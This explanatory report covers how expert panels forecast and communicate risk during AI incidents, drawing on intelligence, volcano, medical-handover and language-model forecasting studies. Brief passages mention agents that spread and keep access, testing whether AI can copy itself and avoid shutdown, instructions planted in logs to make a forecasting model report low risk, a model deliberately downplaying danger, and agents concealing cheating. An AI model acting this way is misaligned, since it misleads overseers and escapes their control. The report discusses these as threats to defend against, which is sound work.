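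In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's well-known study of political experts. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

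Two specialists from outside the analysts' division judged the outcomes. Each graded a different set of forecasts, plus 50 that both graded, and they agreed on 90% of those 50. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their wording was too vague to settle. Including these with partial marks worsened the average Brier score only from 0.074 to 0.090, so the exclusions don't explain the good results. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes again found good calibration and underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". They found no sign that the analysts had chosen easy topics.

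But an incident panel would have a harder job. Mandel and Barnes' figures imply that the forecast events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, so they were not rare disasters. The analysts also had time to consult colleagues, and a manager reviewed their drafts. The study excluded conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely", which made up 15% of the analysts' judgments and would make up most of a panel's.

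One of the study's findings would be dangerous if a panel applied it directly. Mandel and Barnes showed that making the forecasts more extreme could reduce the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to under 5. With this correction, 25% becomes 10%, and 10% becomes zero. The invented panel's 2% chance that the public loses an essential service would also become zero. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. The pandemic experts would have needed to make their forecasts less extreme.

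The two groups may have differed because the analysts answered to managers and sceptical readers, while most of the pandemic experts had little to lose. Their tasks also differed, as the analysts gave probabilities for statements that would turn out true or false, while the pandemic experts mostly gave ranges for numbers. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which professionals gave 90% ranges in their own fields. In every study, the ranges were too narrow on average. A panel estimating how many servers the agents will reach should therefore widen its range, but it has no similar reason to adjust its yes-or-no probabilities.

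The American forecasting tournament of 2011–2015 offers some evidence on how to improve such judgments. Its forecasters were about three percentage points too confident overall. Training reduced their overconfidence, and working in teams made them more accurate. Training and teams together reduced the overconfidence to about one point. Forecasters who updated often also did better. These results came from volunteers who answered many questions over months, so a panel would need similar practice between incidents.

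It is much harder to say whether such methods are more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared reports with an internal prediction market in which American intelligence staff bet on events. The reports rarely contained numbers, so analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own opinions. The analysts' forecasts were also about as accurate as the market, and slightly more accurate once they had read the reports. Researchers cannot settle the question properly unless the reports themselves contain numbers.

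### Forecasts about AI

Experts have a short record of forecasting how fast AI will progress, and on at least one prominent question they underestimated it. Since June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The most optimistic quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30% or less.

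In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". The median forecast had been a 60% chance over 15 years, or about 6% a year if spread evenly, which implied that a solution that soon was unlikely. One question doesn't prove a general bias, and many of the others won't be settled until 2030 or 2040. But the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of comparable questions, so the public's forecasts will look even worse if AI keeps outpacing the experts' forecasts.

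Some of the survey's results are also awkward to score. Its organisers first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. They had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the world, and corrected the report after readers objected. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, because someone could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it has.

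All of these questions concern gradual trends. An incident panel has to judge whether something will go badly wrong in the next few days, and someone who is good at forecasting test scores may not be especially good at that. The survey has begun to include questions about harmful events, but they cover years, and nobody can score the answers yet. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. The experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come by 2035 as afterwards.

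Experts and superforecasters in that survey also gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The models were already public, so the suspension didn't count and the question remains open. Anyone who expected governments to intervene soon was broadly right, but that forecast won't be scored as correct unless one of these authorities restricts a first release by 2030.

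Earlier work by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that discussion alone won't settle the larger disagreements. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

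The groups then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to that question but doesn't answer it. However, the institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. A panel with members from both camps may therefore disagree widely when an incident starts, and should focus its discussion on the logs rather than on whether AI will end the world.

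Nobody seems to have published a scored set of probabilities that experts gave during an AI incident.

### Rare events

A panel could build such a record for some of its questions, but hardly for the worst outcomes. Suppose it gives a 2% chance that the public will lose an essential service in each of 50 separate incidents. If 2% is right, there is a 36% chance that no such loss occurs in any of them. If the true chance is 4%, twice the panel's estimate, there is still a 13% chance of no losses, and officials could easily mistake that luck for good judgment.

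The same caution applies to the Montserrat scientists, who were never surprised by a hazard. Even if their 75 life-critical forecasts had been fully independent, that record would still be consistent with a surprise rate of up to about 4%.

An event tree makes some of the panel's judgments easier to check. In the invented incident, the three steps behind the 2% were keeping access (0.5), spreading (0.4) and disrupting a service (0.1). In 50 similar incidents, investigators could check the first step every time, which is enough to tell 0.5 from 0.3. They could check the second only in the 25 or so incidents where the agents kept access, and the third only in the ten or so where the agents also spread. The panel would expect one disruption in those ten. The 0.1, which the 2% depends on, would therefore still be mostly a guess after 50 incidents.

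## Fatigue, shifts and help from AI forecasters

A panel that judges well on the first day of an incident may judge badly by the fifth because its members have slept too little. This is especially dangerous when the panel's main job is to update its judgments as the evidence changes. Working in shifts helps, although each new shift has to take over a judgment it didn't make. AI models don't get tired, but they have other weaknesses.

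### What lost sleep does to judgment

In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Whitney, Hinson and colleagues kept 13 people awake for 62 hours and compared them with 13 others who slept normally. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. They could learn which numbers were right because they earned pretend money for correct responses and lost it for mistakes. The researchers then swapped the right and wrong numbers without telling them. Rested participants adjusted after 8 to 16 numbers, according to Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, a university news article. The sleep-deprived participants had almost no success even after 40.

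The tired participants' working memory was not significantly worse, and lapses of attention couldn't explain the failure. Their skin also reacted less to the results, a sign of weaker emotion. Whitney and colleagues suggest that a tired person may notice a mistake without having much emotional reaction to it, or without connecting it to the choice that caused it.

This may be why, according to *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, earlier laboratory studies of logical reasoning and complex decisions typically found that sleep loss had minimal effects. Problems appear when people have to learn from outcomes, as in a card game where players must work out which decks pay best. A tired panel could therefore hold a sensible discussion and do the arithmetic correctly, yet leave yesterday's estimate unchanged.

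Few panel members will stay awake for 62 hours, and 26 people is a small sample. But in a later experiment with 19 people, 30.5 hours awake caused the same kind of failure. Someone who got up at 7 a.m. on Monday and worked through the night would reach that point at 1:30 p.m. on Tuesday. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people used negative feedback less well after only eight hours of sleep deprivation. Several short nights in a row may have a similar effect. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* tentatively suggests that people who are short of sleep in this way still respond to rewards but put less effort into adding up results over time.

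None of these tasks looks much like a round. In a round, panel members have 15 minutes to answer privately and colleagues can point out what they have missed, which probably helps unless everyone has been up all night.

A member who has worked through the night should miss every round until they have had a full night's sleep, even if they are willing to continue, because a nap isn't enough to restore their decision-making. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then spent three hours in bed. They still made more errors than before the sleep loss, and returned to normal only after a further night with eight hours in bed.

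The evidence is much weaker for "decision fatigue", the idea that making many decisions wears out people's judgment even when they have slept. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session.

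The laboratory evidence has also weakened. A 2010 review led by Martin Hagger found that using self-control on one task worsened people's performance on the next by an average of 0.62 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues then had 23 laboratories repeat one such experiment with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero (*A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, 2016). Limiting the number of questions per round still makes sense, but sleep should be a panel's first priority.

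The facilitator could also collect better evidence by asking members, with each private answer, how long they have been awake. After a few incidents and exercises, it might be clear whether tired members revise their judgments too little.

### What long crises did to other experts

*Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop for people who had worked on Britain's COVID-19 modelling. The 27 attendees included several members of SPI-M-O, the committee that agreed the weekly estimates of R. They described teams that felt unable to say no and relied on one or two people for key tasks. Those teams were so busy reacting that they couldn't train newcomers or hand work over properly, which made it hard to use extra staff even when they could get them.

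People at every level had overworked to the point of burnout, some with depression or anxiety, and were reluctant to ask managers or colleagues for support. Professional disagreements sometimes became unusually emotional. This is a concern for a panel, whose rounds depend on members disagreeing openly and then changing their minds.

The workshop gathered memories and opinions, so it can't show whether tired modellers produced worse estimates. Few people who had left the field attended, so Sherratt and colleagues think the workshop missed some of the worst experiences, but people with complaints may have been keener to come. A follow-up a year later, *Improving modelling for epidemic response*, collected the views of 14 participants. They said that unsustainable working practices were continuing and that funders still gave outbreak modelling too little priority between emergencies.

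The facilitator is the person on an AI panel most likely to become irreplaceable, because they know the evidence, the wording of the questions and the officials' timetable, and work in every round while members come and go. A panel should train at least three facilitators before any incident and have them take turns in exercises.

Volcano observatories have given staffing more thought, because eruptions have repeatedly exhausted their staff. *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises* recommends that a small duty team take turns being on call, for example a week at a time. Duty staff carry dedicated phones and can check the data from home. Automatic alarms alert them when a reading crosses a threshold, so in some cases the observatory doesn't need to be staffed around the clock. The guidelines also recommend checklists, so that tired people don't forget routine steps, and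 advance agreements to borrow staff from universities and other agencies.

Moran, Neal and Murray (2024), in *U.S. Geological Survey Volcano Science Center Response Plan for Significant Volcanic Events*, warn managers not to wait for people to complain. Staff are usually eager to work long hours at the start of a crisis, and may not realise they have taken on too much until well after the first symptoms of burnout appear. A person in charge who becomes slow to decide or hard to reach may be burning out. Under the plan, a staff rotation coordinator keeps a master schedule, looks for people to fill posts at least a week ahead, and makes sure night workers have somewhere quiet to sleep during the day.

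An AI panel needs a coordinator other than the facilitator. The coordinator should be able to send a member home, since the people who most need rest may be the least likely to ask for it.

### Two rosters

A panel can staff its seats around the clock or bring members in only for rounds. With the second approach, a five-seat panel that plans for one round a day, and a second each day if needed, must have five members available for each of 14 two-hour rounds a week.

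| | Seats always filled | Members come in for rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours a week | 5 × 168 = 840 | 5 × 14 × 2 = 140 |
| Hours per person | 40 | 20 |
| People needed | 21 | 7 |

Members on the first roster would spend only a sixth of their paid hours in rounds. They could use some of the rest to read logs, but few organisations could find 21 suitable experts, and even fewer could pay them for the time between rounds.

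The Alaska Volcano Observatory, which does a related job, has run its eruption responses both on site and remotely. *Examples of eruption response teams from the Alaska Volcano Observatory* (Coombs, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes how it staffed an operations room continuously during eruptions such as Augustine in 2006 and Redoubt in 2009. In later responses, including Bogoslof in 2016–2017, a virtual team handled the warnings. But the observatory has monitored its volcanoes with instruments and alarms for years, and an AI panel would need something similar before it could safely replace a staffed room with a remote team.

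The cheaper roster is slower at night. Five people who are already at work could start a round within minutes, whereas a facilitator with a list of phone numbers might need an hour to find five who are awake enough to help. In the second invented incident, the agents need 12 hours to spread. Evidence-gathering, the round, delivery and the shutdown already take 13 hours, and the extra hour makes it 14. The panel is too late on either roster, so the actions that the company and officials agree in advance matter more than the choice of roster. In a slightly slower incident, the extra hour could determine whether the panel is in time.

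It also leaves members less familiar with the incident. Those who come in for two hours may miss a slow change that someone watching all day would notice, and they depend heavily on the facilitator's summary. If that summary leaves something out, all five will probably miss it.

Seven people are too few because the calculation leaves out reading time, illness and holidays. If each member spends an hour reading before each round, the total rises to 210 person-hours, which would take 11 people working 20 hours each. That fits the earlier rule of having at least twice as many trained members as seats. Twenty hours is half a normal working week, so employers would have to agree in advance to release people at short notice.

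A reasonable compromise is to keep one facilitator on duty at all times and the members on call. Covering the facilitator's seat takes 168 hours a week, or five facilitators working about 34 hours each. With 11 members, that makes 16 people. Keeping all five expert seats filled at all times as well would take 26.

Recruiting members in several time zones would let more of them judge during their own daytime. But a government may refuse to show its evidence to people abroad, and a company may have legal reasons not to send logs to another country. If these restrictions rule out foreign members, the coordinator should at least avoid scheduling regular rounds at night.

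### Handing over to the next shift

People need shifts in order to rest, but information can be lost at each change of shift. The best evidence on how to reduce that loss comes from hospitals. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a handover routine called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The routine has five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the doctor coming on duty repeats the main points back.

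The researchers measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the routine, and then measured errors for another six. They reviewed 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm from preventable errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

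The study had no control group, so something else may have improved in the meantime. The rate of harm that better care couldn't have prevented hardly changed, which is some evidence against that. However, the nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. The two doctors who classified each suspected error didn't know the period, but they agreed only about 70% of the time. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which looks like too large a drop to be due to better handovers alone. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a later study that introduced the routine at 32 hospitals, including some for adults, and reports a large reduction there too.

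The routine also came with workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell which part reduced errors. A panel that copies the five headings but skips the practice may gain very little. Still, diagnostic errors fell by about a third, while medication errors barely changed. Diagnosis is closer to what a panel does, so the result is moderately encouraging.

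Here is how a handover might look in the invented incident after 24 quiet hours:

| Part of I-PASS | What the outgoing facilitator passes on |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | The chance that the agents keep access and spread by hour 72 is 0.14. Over the next 72 hours it is 0.20 |
| Patient summary | The company has cancelled the passwords and keys it knows about. No other organisation has reported a break-in. The facilitator adds the reasons behind the highest and lowest answers |
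| Action list | The company is still searching its backup systems and expects to finish by noon |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If another organisation reports a server name linked to the agents, call an extra round. If the developer shuts down its other agents, rewrite the questions |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming facilitator repeats the main points and asks about anything unclear |

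A tired outgoing shift can easily neglect contingency plans. These plans are especially useful to people who lose track of changed circumstances, because members wrote them while still fresh, listing what would change their estimates. If one of those things happens and the estimate doesn't change in the next round, the facilitator should ask why.

Handing over the facilitator's job takes more than a five-minute talk. Moran and colleagues recommend that the people leading a volcano response overlap with their replacements for at least one or two days, and that the person in charge include their successor in all communications and decisions for several days before handing over. A panel could similarly have the next facilitator sit in on two or three rounds.

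### The last shift's number

The first line of that handover could bias the next round. People who see a number before they estimate something tend to stay near it, even if the number is meaningless. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. The last shift's estimate is a much more sensible starting point than a number from a wheel, so it is harder to resist.

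Suppose a panel puts the chance of spread in the next 72 hours at 0.20, and new evidence justifies 0.40. If the panel moves its estimate only halfway to 0.40 each round, it will issue 0.30, then 0.35, then 0.375. With two rounds a day, an official who would order a shutdown at 0.36 would do so a day late.

The remedy is to give incoming members the evidence, the questions and the list of unfinished work, but to withhold the last estimate and the arguments for it until they have answered privately. The facilitator can then reveal both, and the group can discuss any difference before the second private answer. Members who sat in the last round already know its result, so showing them the 0.14 that comes from the passing of time alone does little further harm.

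A large gap between the two shifts' estimates is useful information. If the outgoing members said 0.20 and the incoming members say 0.45 without having seen that number, one group has probably misread the evidence or seen something the other hasn't. If the incoming members had seen the 0.20 first, they might have said 0.25, and nobody would have looked for the reason they disagreed.

However, the old estimate may reflect hours of work that the written summary doesn't capture, and new members who ignore it may be less well informed. They should see it before they give their final answers.

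Changing members can also shift the median when nobody has changed their mind. In the invented incident, the five answers were 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, with a median of 0.20. Suppose the two lowest members go off duty, and their replacements answer 0.30 and 0.40 on the same evidence. The median rises to 0.30. An official might think the danger has grown by half, although only the membership has changed.

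The coordinator should replace one or two members at a time and avoid sending home together people who tend to agree with one another. The facilitator can also compare the answers of members who took part in both rounds. In this example, their median stayed at 0.30, so the officials should be told that the rise came from new members.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer the panel's questions as readily at 3 a.m. as at noon, and they have become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests them on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so they can't have memorised them. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The best models had already passed the general public, and the institute projected that models would match superforecasters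 around late 2026. Models have advanced a great deal since GPT-4.5, so a panel shouldn't assume that its human members forecast better.

ForecastBench covers subjects with plenty of public information, such as economic statistics and news events. During an incident, the best evidence is in private logs, and there may be no useful history to consult.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested a method closer to a panel's work. They had one language model play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The simulated experts gave reasons for their estimates and went through the usual Delphi rounds, with the same model summarising the answers. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and the simulated version doesn't require anyone to meet.

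To check the simulated experts against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used published results from three tests of AI agents' cybersecurity skills. They hid one result at a time and asked the experts to estimate it from the others, in a single round. The estimates from experts played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Estimates that just used the average of the other agents' results were off by 12 to 20 points.

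Most of that accuracy depended on knowing which agents had taken the tests. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates were little better than noise. Early in an incident, nobody may know which model the agents are running on, as happened for several days in the Hugging Face breach. A language model that forecasts well on named systems might do much worse then.

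Lorenz and Fritz also compared the simulated panels with human experts. On five questions from Murray and colleagues about AI-assisted malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5.0. But nobody knows the right answers to those questions, so the comparison measures only agreement. The panels agreed less on distant forecasts and on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, so a panel should be especially careful with a model's estimate of how many servers the agents will reach.

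The models expressed their uncertainty poorly. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Discussion also moved the experts' estimates closer together, so close agreement at the end was little indication of how reliable the answer was. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread of estimates in the first round, or at the disagreement between different models.

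A model may be most useful before the round starts. In one of the comparisons, four of the five simulated experts on each panel misread a question about ransom payments. The question gave both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay, and the experts multiplied the two when they should have estimated only the amount. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasons, reworded the question and got estimates much closer to the human ones. A facilitator could test draft questions on several models, and might catch a misunderstanding like the one that affected half the volcanologists in the Réunion rehearsal.

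Models can also repeat a judgment without anchoring on their last one if the facilitator starts a new session and leaves out the previous estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the briefing for a study of rising sea levels, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A human panel would have had to meet again to update its estimates.

### Limits on a model's role

Several copies of one model give a group less independent judgment than the same number of separate members would. On one set of questions, simulated experts that ran on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after. When different models were given the same expert role, they differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. If the errors of five copies have a correlation of 0.9 (a made-up figure), the copies together provide roughly as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9)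 ≈ 1.1 independent forecasters.

AI forecasters could still outvote the humans. Suppose the facilitator adds five copies of a model to the invented panel, and each gives an estimate of 0.35. The median rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the same as the model's estimate. If the model counts as one member, the median is 0.25. Using models from different developers is better, but they were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes.

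An attacker could also write some of the evidence. AI agents leave messages, file names and notes in the logs, and any of these could contain instructions meant for a language model, such as an order to report a low risk. Human experts can also fall for planted evidence, but they are unlikely to obey a command hidden in a file name. Jackson and colleagues warn that language models can fail in ways that mask the error in their output, so a wrong answer might look reasonable.

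The facilitator can reduce this danger by giving the model a summary written by investigators instead of the raw logs, although this loses some of the model's speed advantage. If there is no time for a summary, the facilitator can ask the model the same question several times, leaving out a different document each time. If the estimate falls sharply when one file is included, someone should read that file. The model should not have internet access or be able to take any action.

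The third problem is that a forecasting model from the developer whose agents caused the incident may share those agents' blind spots, and so could fail to consider what they are doing. A badly misaligned model might also play down the danger on purpose. There is no evidence that any model has done this on a forecasting panel, but the UN panel reported that agents in OpenAI's training and tests had tried to conceal cheating, so it would be careless to rule it out.

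The rule for company staff also applies to AI models. The panel can use a model from a developer involved in the incident as a source of information, for example on where similar agents might go next, but should leave its probabilities out of the forecast. The model's similarity to the agents may even make its information more useful. When nobody knows whose agents are responsible, the facilitator should use models from at least three developers and check how much the forecast changes without each one.

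Sending an incident's logs to a commercial model could mean handing them to the company under investigation. The panel could avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Two of the three open-weight models that Lorenz and Fritz tested, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the two commercial ones. The panel should use the same version of its chosen model throughout the incident, because an upgrade could change the estimate even when the evidence hasn't changed.

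At night, a model could rerun the panel's questions every hour as evidence arrives and alert the facilitator on duty if its estimate changes a lot. If each run has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, eight hourly runs would produce at least one false alarm on about one night in seven. That rate is tolerable if the facilitator checks the evidence before phoning sleeping members.

In each round, members should see the models' estimates only after giving their first private answers, for the same reason that they shouldn't see the last shift's number. For now, the median should include only the human members' estimates, with the models' estimates shown next to it. This may well reduce accuracy somewhat if models are already the better forecasters. But nobody has tested them on live AI incidents, when attackers have the most reason to mislead them.

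The facilitator should score the models and the human members on the same questions. The questions have to come from new incidents or invented exercises, because a model may have learned how old incidents ended. If a model beats the human median over a few hundred settled questions from several incidents, it will be hard to justify leaving its forecasts out of the result.

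## Stating probability, confidence and dissent

Officials see only what the panel sends them after a round, perhaps a few lines on a phone. Careless wording can waste most of the work behind those lines, and the easiest way to do this is to replace the numerical probability with a word.

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what the phrase meant. Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The other man was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed the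 text what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

The phrase also made it hard to follow a change. A second estimate in 1951 found no new evidence that the Kremlin had decided to attack, but concluded that military preparations in the region gave "added emphasis" to the serious possibility. A reader couldn't tell whether the odds had gone up by two percentage points or by thirty. (The attack never came.)

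Kent wanted to attach numbers to a few standard phrases, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. His colleagues mostly resisted, and the CIA later acknowledged in its introduction to his essay that his efforts did not prevail.

Publishing a scale doesn't guarantee that readers will use it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements containing the standard American terms and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Without a guide, 32% of the answers matched the official meanings. Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up box helped very little. Showing the range in brackets straight after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the share to 66%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong.

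### Two official scales

The American terms come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies.) Its percentages, which *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) also lists, differ from those on the "probability yardstick" that British intelligence analysts use:

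| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

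The British and American scales are both poor ways to report updates. The British scale has deliberate gaps, to discourage arguments over whether something is 20% or 21%, but the invented panel's 0.50 chance that the agents keep their access falls into a gap and so has no British term. On the American scale, the panel's 0.20 chance of spread is on the line between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". A trivial rise from 0.19 to 0.21 would therefore change the term, while a doubling from 0.21 to 0.42 would not.

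Replacing numerical probabilities with words also reduces accuracy. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the American tournament of 2011–2015 and rounded them to ranges like those in ICD 203. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short horizons.

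Suppose an official hears "unlikely" and assumes the middle of the American range, 32.5%, when the panel meant 20%. If 20% is right, the expected Brier score worsens by a tenth, from 0.16 to about 0.176. Even a misreading this small could easily lead the official to make the wrong decision.

Some practitioners want fewer, broader probability categories. An essay in The Cipher Brief argues for them on the grounds that no person or AI model can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Its author has written and edited thousands of assessments, and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. That recollection is good evidence of analysts' habits, but the argument about precision is weaker, because five of the seven ICD 203 ranges are at least ten points wide and Friedman's team found that more precise numbers carried information.

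Experts don't always express probabilities well, though. *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment* (Donovan, Eiser and Sparks, 2017) reports a 2011 survey of staff at volcano observatories. Respondents judged the likelihood of a major eruption at the same volcano on a seven-point scale, as "1 chance in" some number, and by naming the period within which an eruption was certain or had an even chance. Of 70 respondents, 71% gave inconsistent answers at least once. It is inconsistent, for example, to say that an eruption is certain within 20 years but give it one chance in ten over the next 30. Some scientists were uncomfortable giving any number.

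The survey had no facilitator to query the answers. It is a reason to check members' answers for contradictions, which is much easier with numbers than with words, because it is unclear whether "unlikely" and "a real concern" contradict each other.

### Likelihood and confidence

Confidence is meant to describe how far a probability estimate could move in response to information you could easily learn. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If two boxers you have never heard of are about to fight, you might also give one of them a 50% chance of winning. A glance at their records could move the boxing estimate to 90%, but nothing you could easily learn would change the coin estimate.

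ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers mix them up, and analysts do too. A paper from the National Intelligence University finds that agencies have struggled to apply the rule because the directive never defined the confidence levels, and it raises the question of whether agencies should use them at all.

The best-known case of this confusion is the search for Osama bin Laden. By the spring of 2011, the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but had no clear picture of the man it suspected was bin Laden. Officials gave President Obama probabilities ranging from 30 or 40% up to 95% that bin Laden was there. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. He explained that the officials had much the same evidence, but those who had spent years successfully hunting al-Qaeda tended to be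 confident, while those who remembered the agency's mistake about Iraq's weapons were wary.

Obama found the discussion confusing. He told his advisers it was a coin toss and later complained that the probabilities had disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information. He ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there.

Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2015 that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single figure without losing anything the decision needs. If Obama had no reason to trust one adviser more than another, he could have averaged their answers. Four figures close to the reported ones, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, average about 0.69. Disagreement is not a reason to fall back on 50%, and doing so here discarded evidence that pointed fairly clearly one way. This made no difference because Obama was willing to act at 50%, but it might have mattered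 if the raid had been riskier.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also proposed defining confidence as how far the estimate might shift if people gathered more information, which is more useful because an official can use it to decide whether to wait. At Abbottabad, months of surveillance had failed to identify the man, so another month would probably not have changed the estimate much, and every week added to the risk of a leak. Low confidence in the evidence was therefore a weak reason for delay. It could be an excellent reason to wait during an AI incident, when a log search might produce new evidence within hours.

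### L'Aquila

A sound judgment can be distorted by the time it reaches the public. In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a larger earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that most seismologists reject. After a stronger shock on 30 March, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection service, arranged for the national commission on major risks to meet in the city the next day. In a phone call that police happened to be recording, Bertolaso described the meeting as a media operation to reassure people.

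The meeting lasted about an hour. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, said that a large earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that he couldn't completely rule it out. Most of the scientists then went home without speaking to the press.

Many residents heard from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the civil protection service's deputy head. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said the scientific community had told him there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. Seismologists consider that reasoning wrong. When the interviewer suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed.

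At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Two noticeable shocks had come in the hours before it. Many local families traditionally spent the night outdoors after such shocks, but relatives testified that the official reassurance had persuaded some of the victims to stay in bed.

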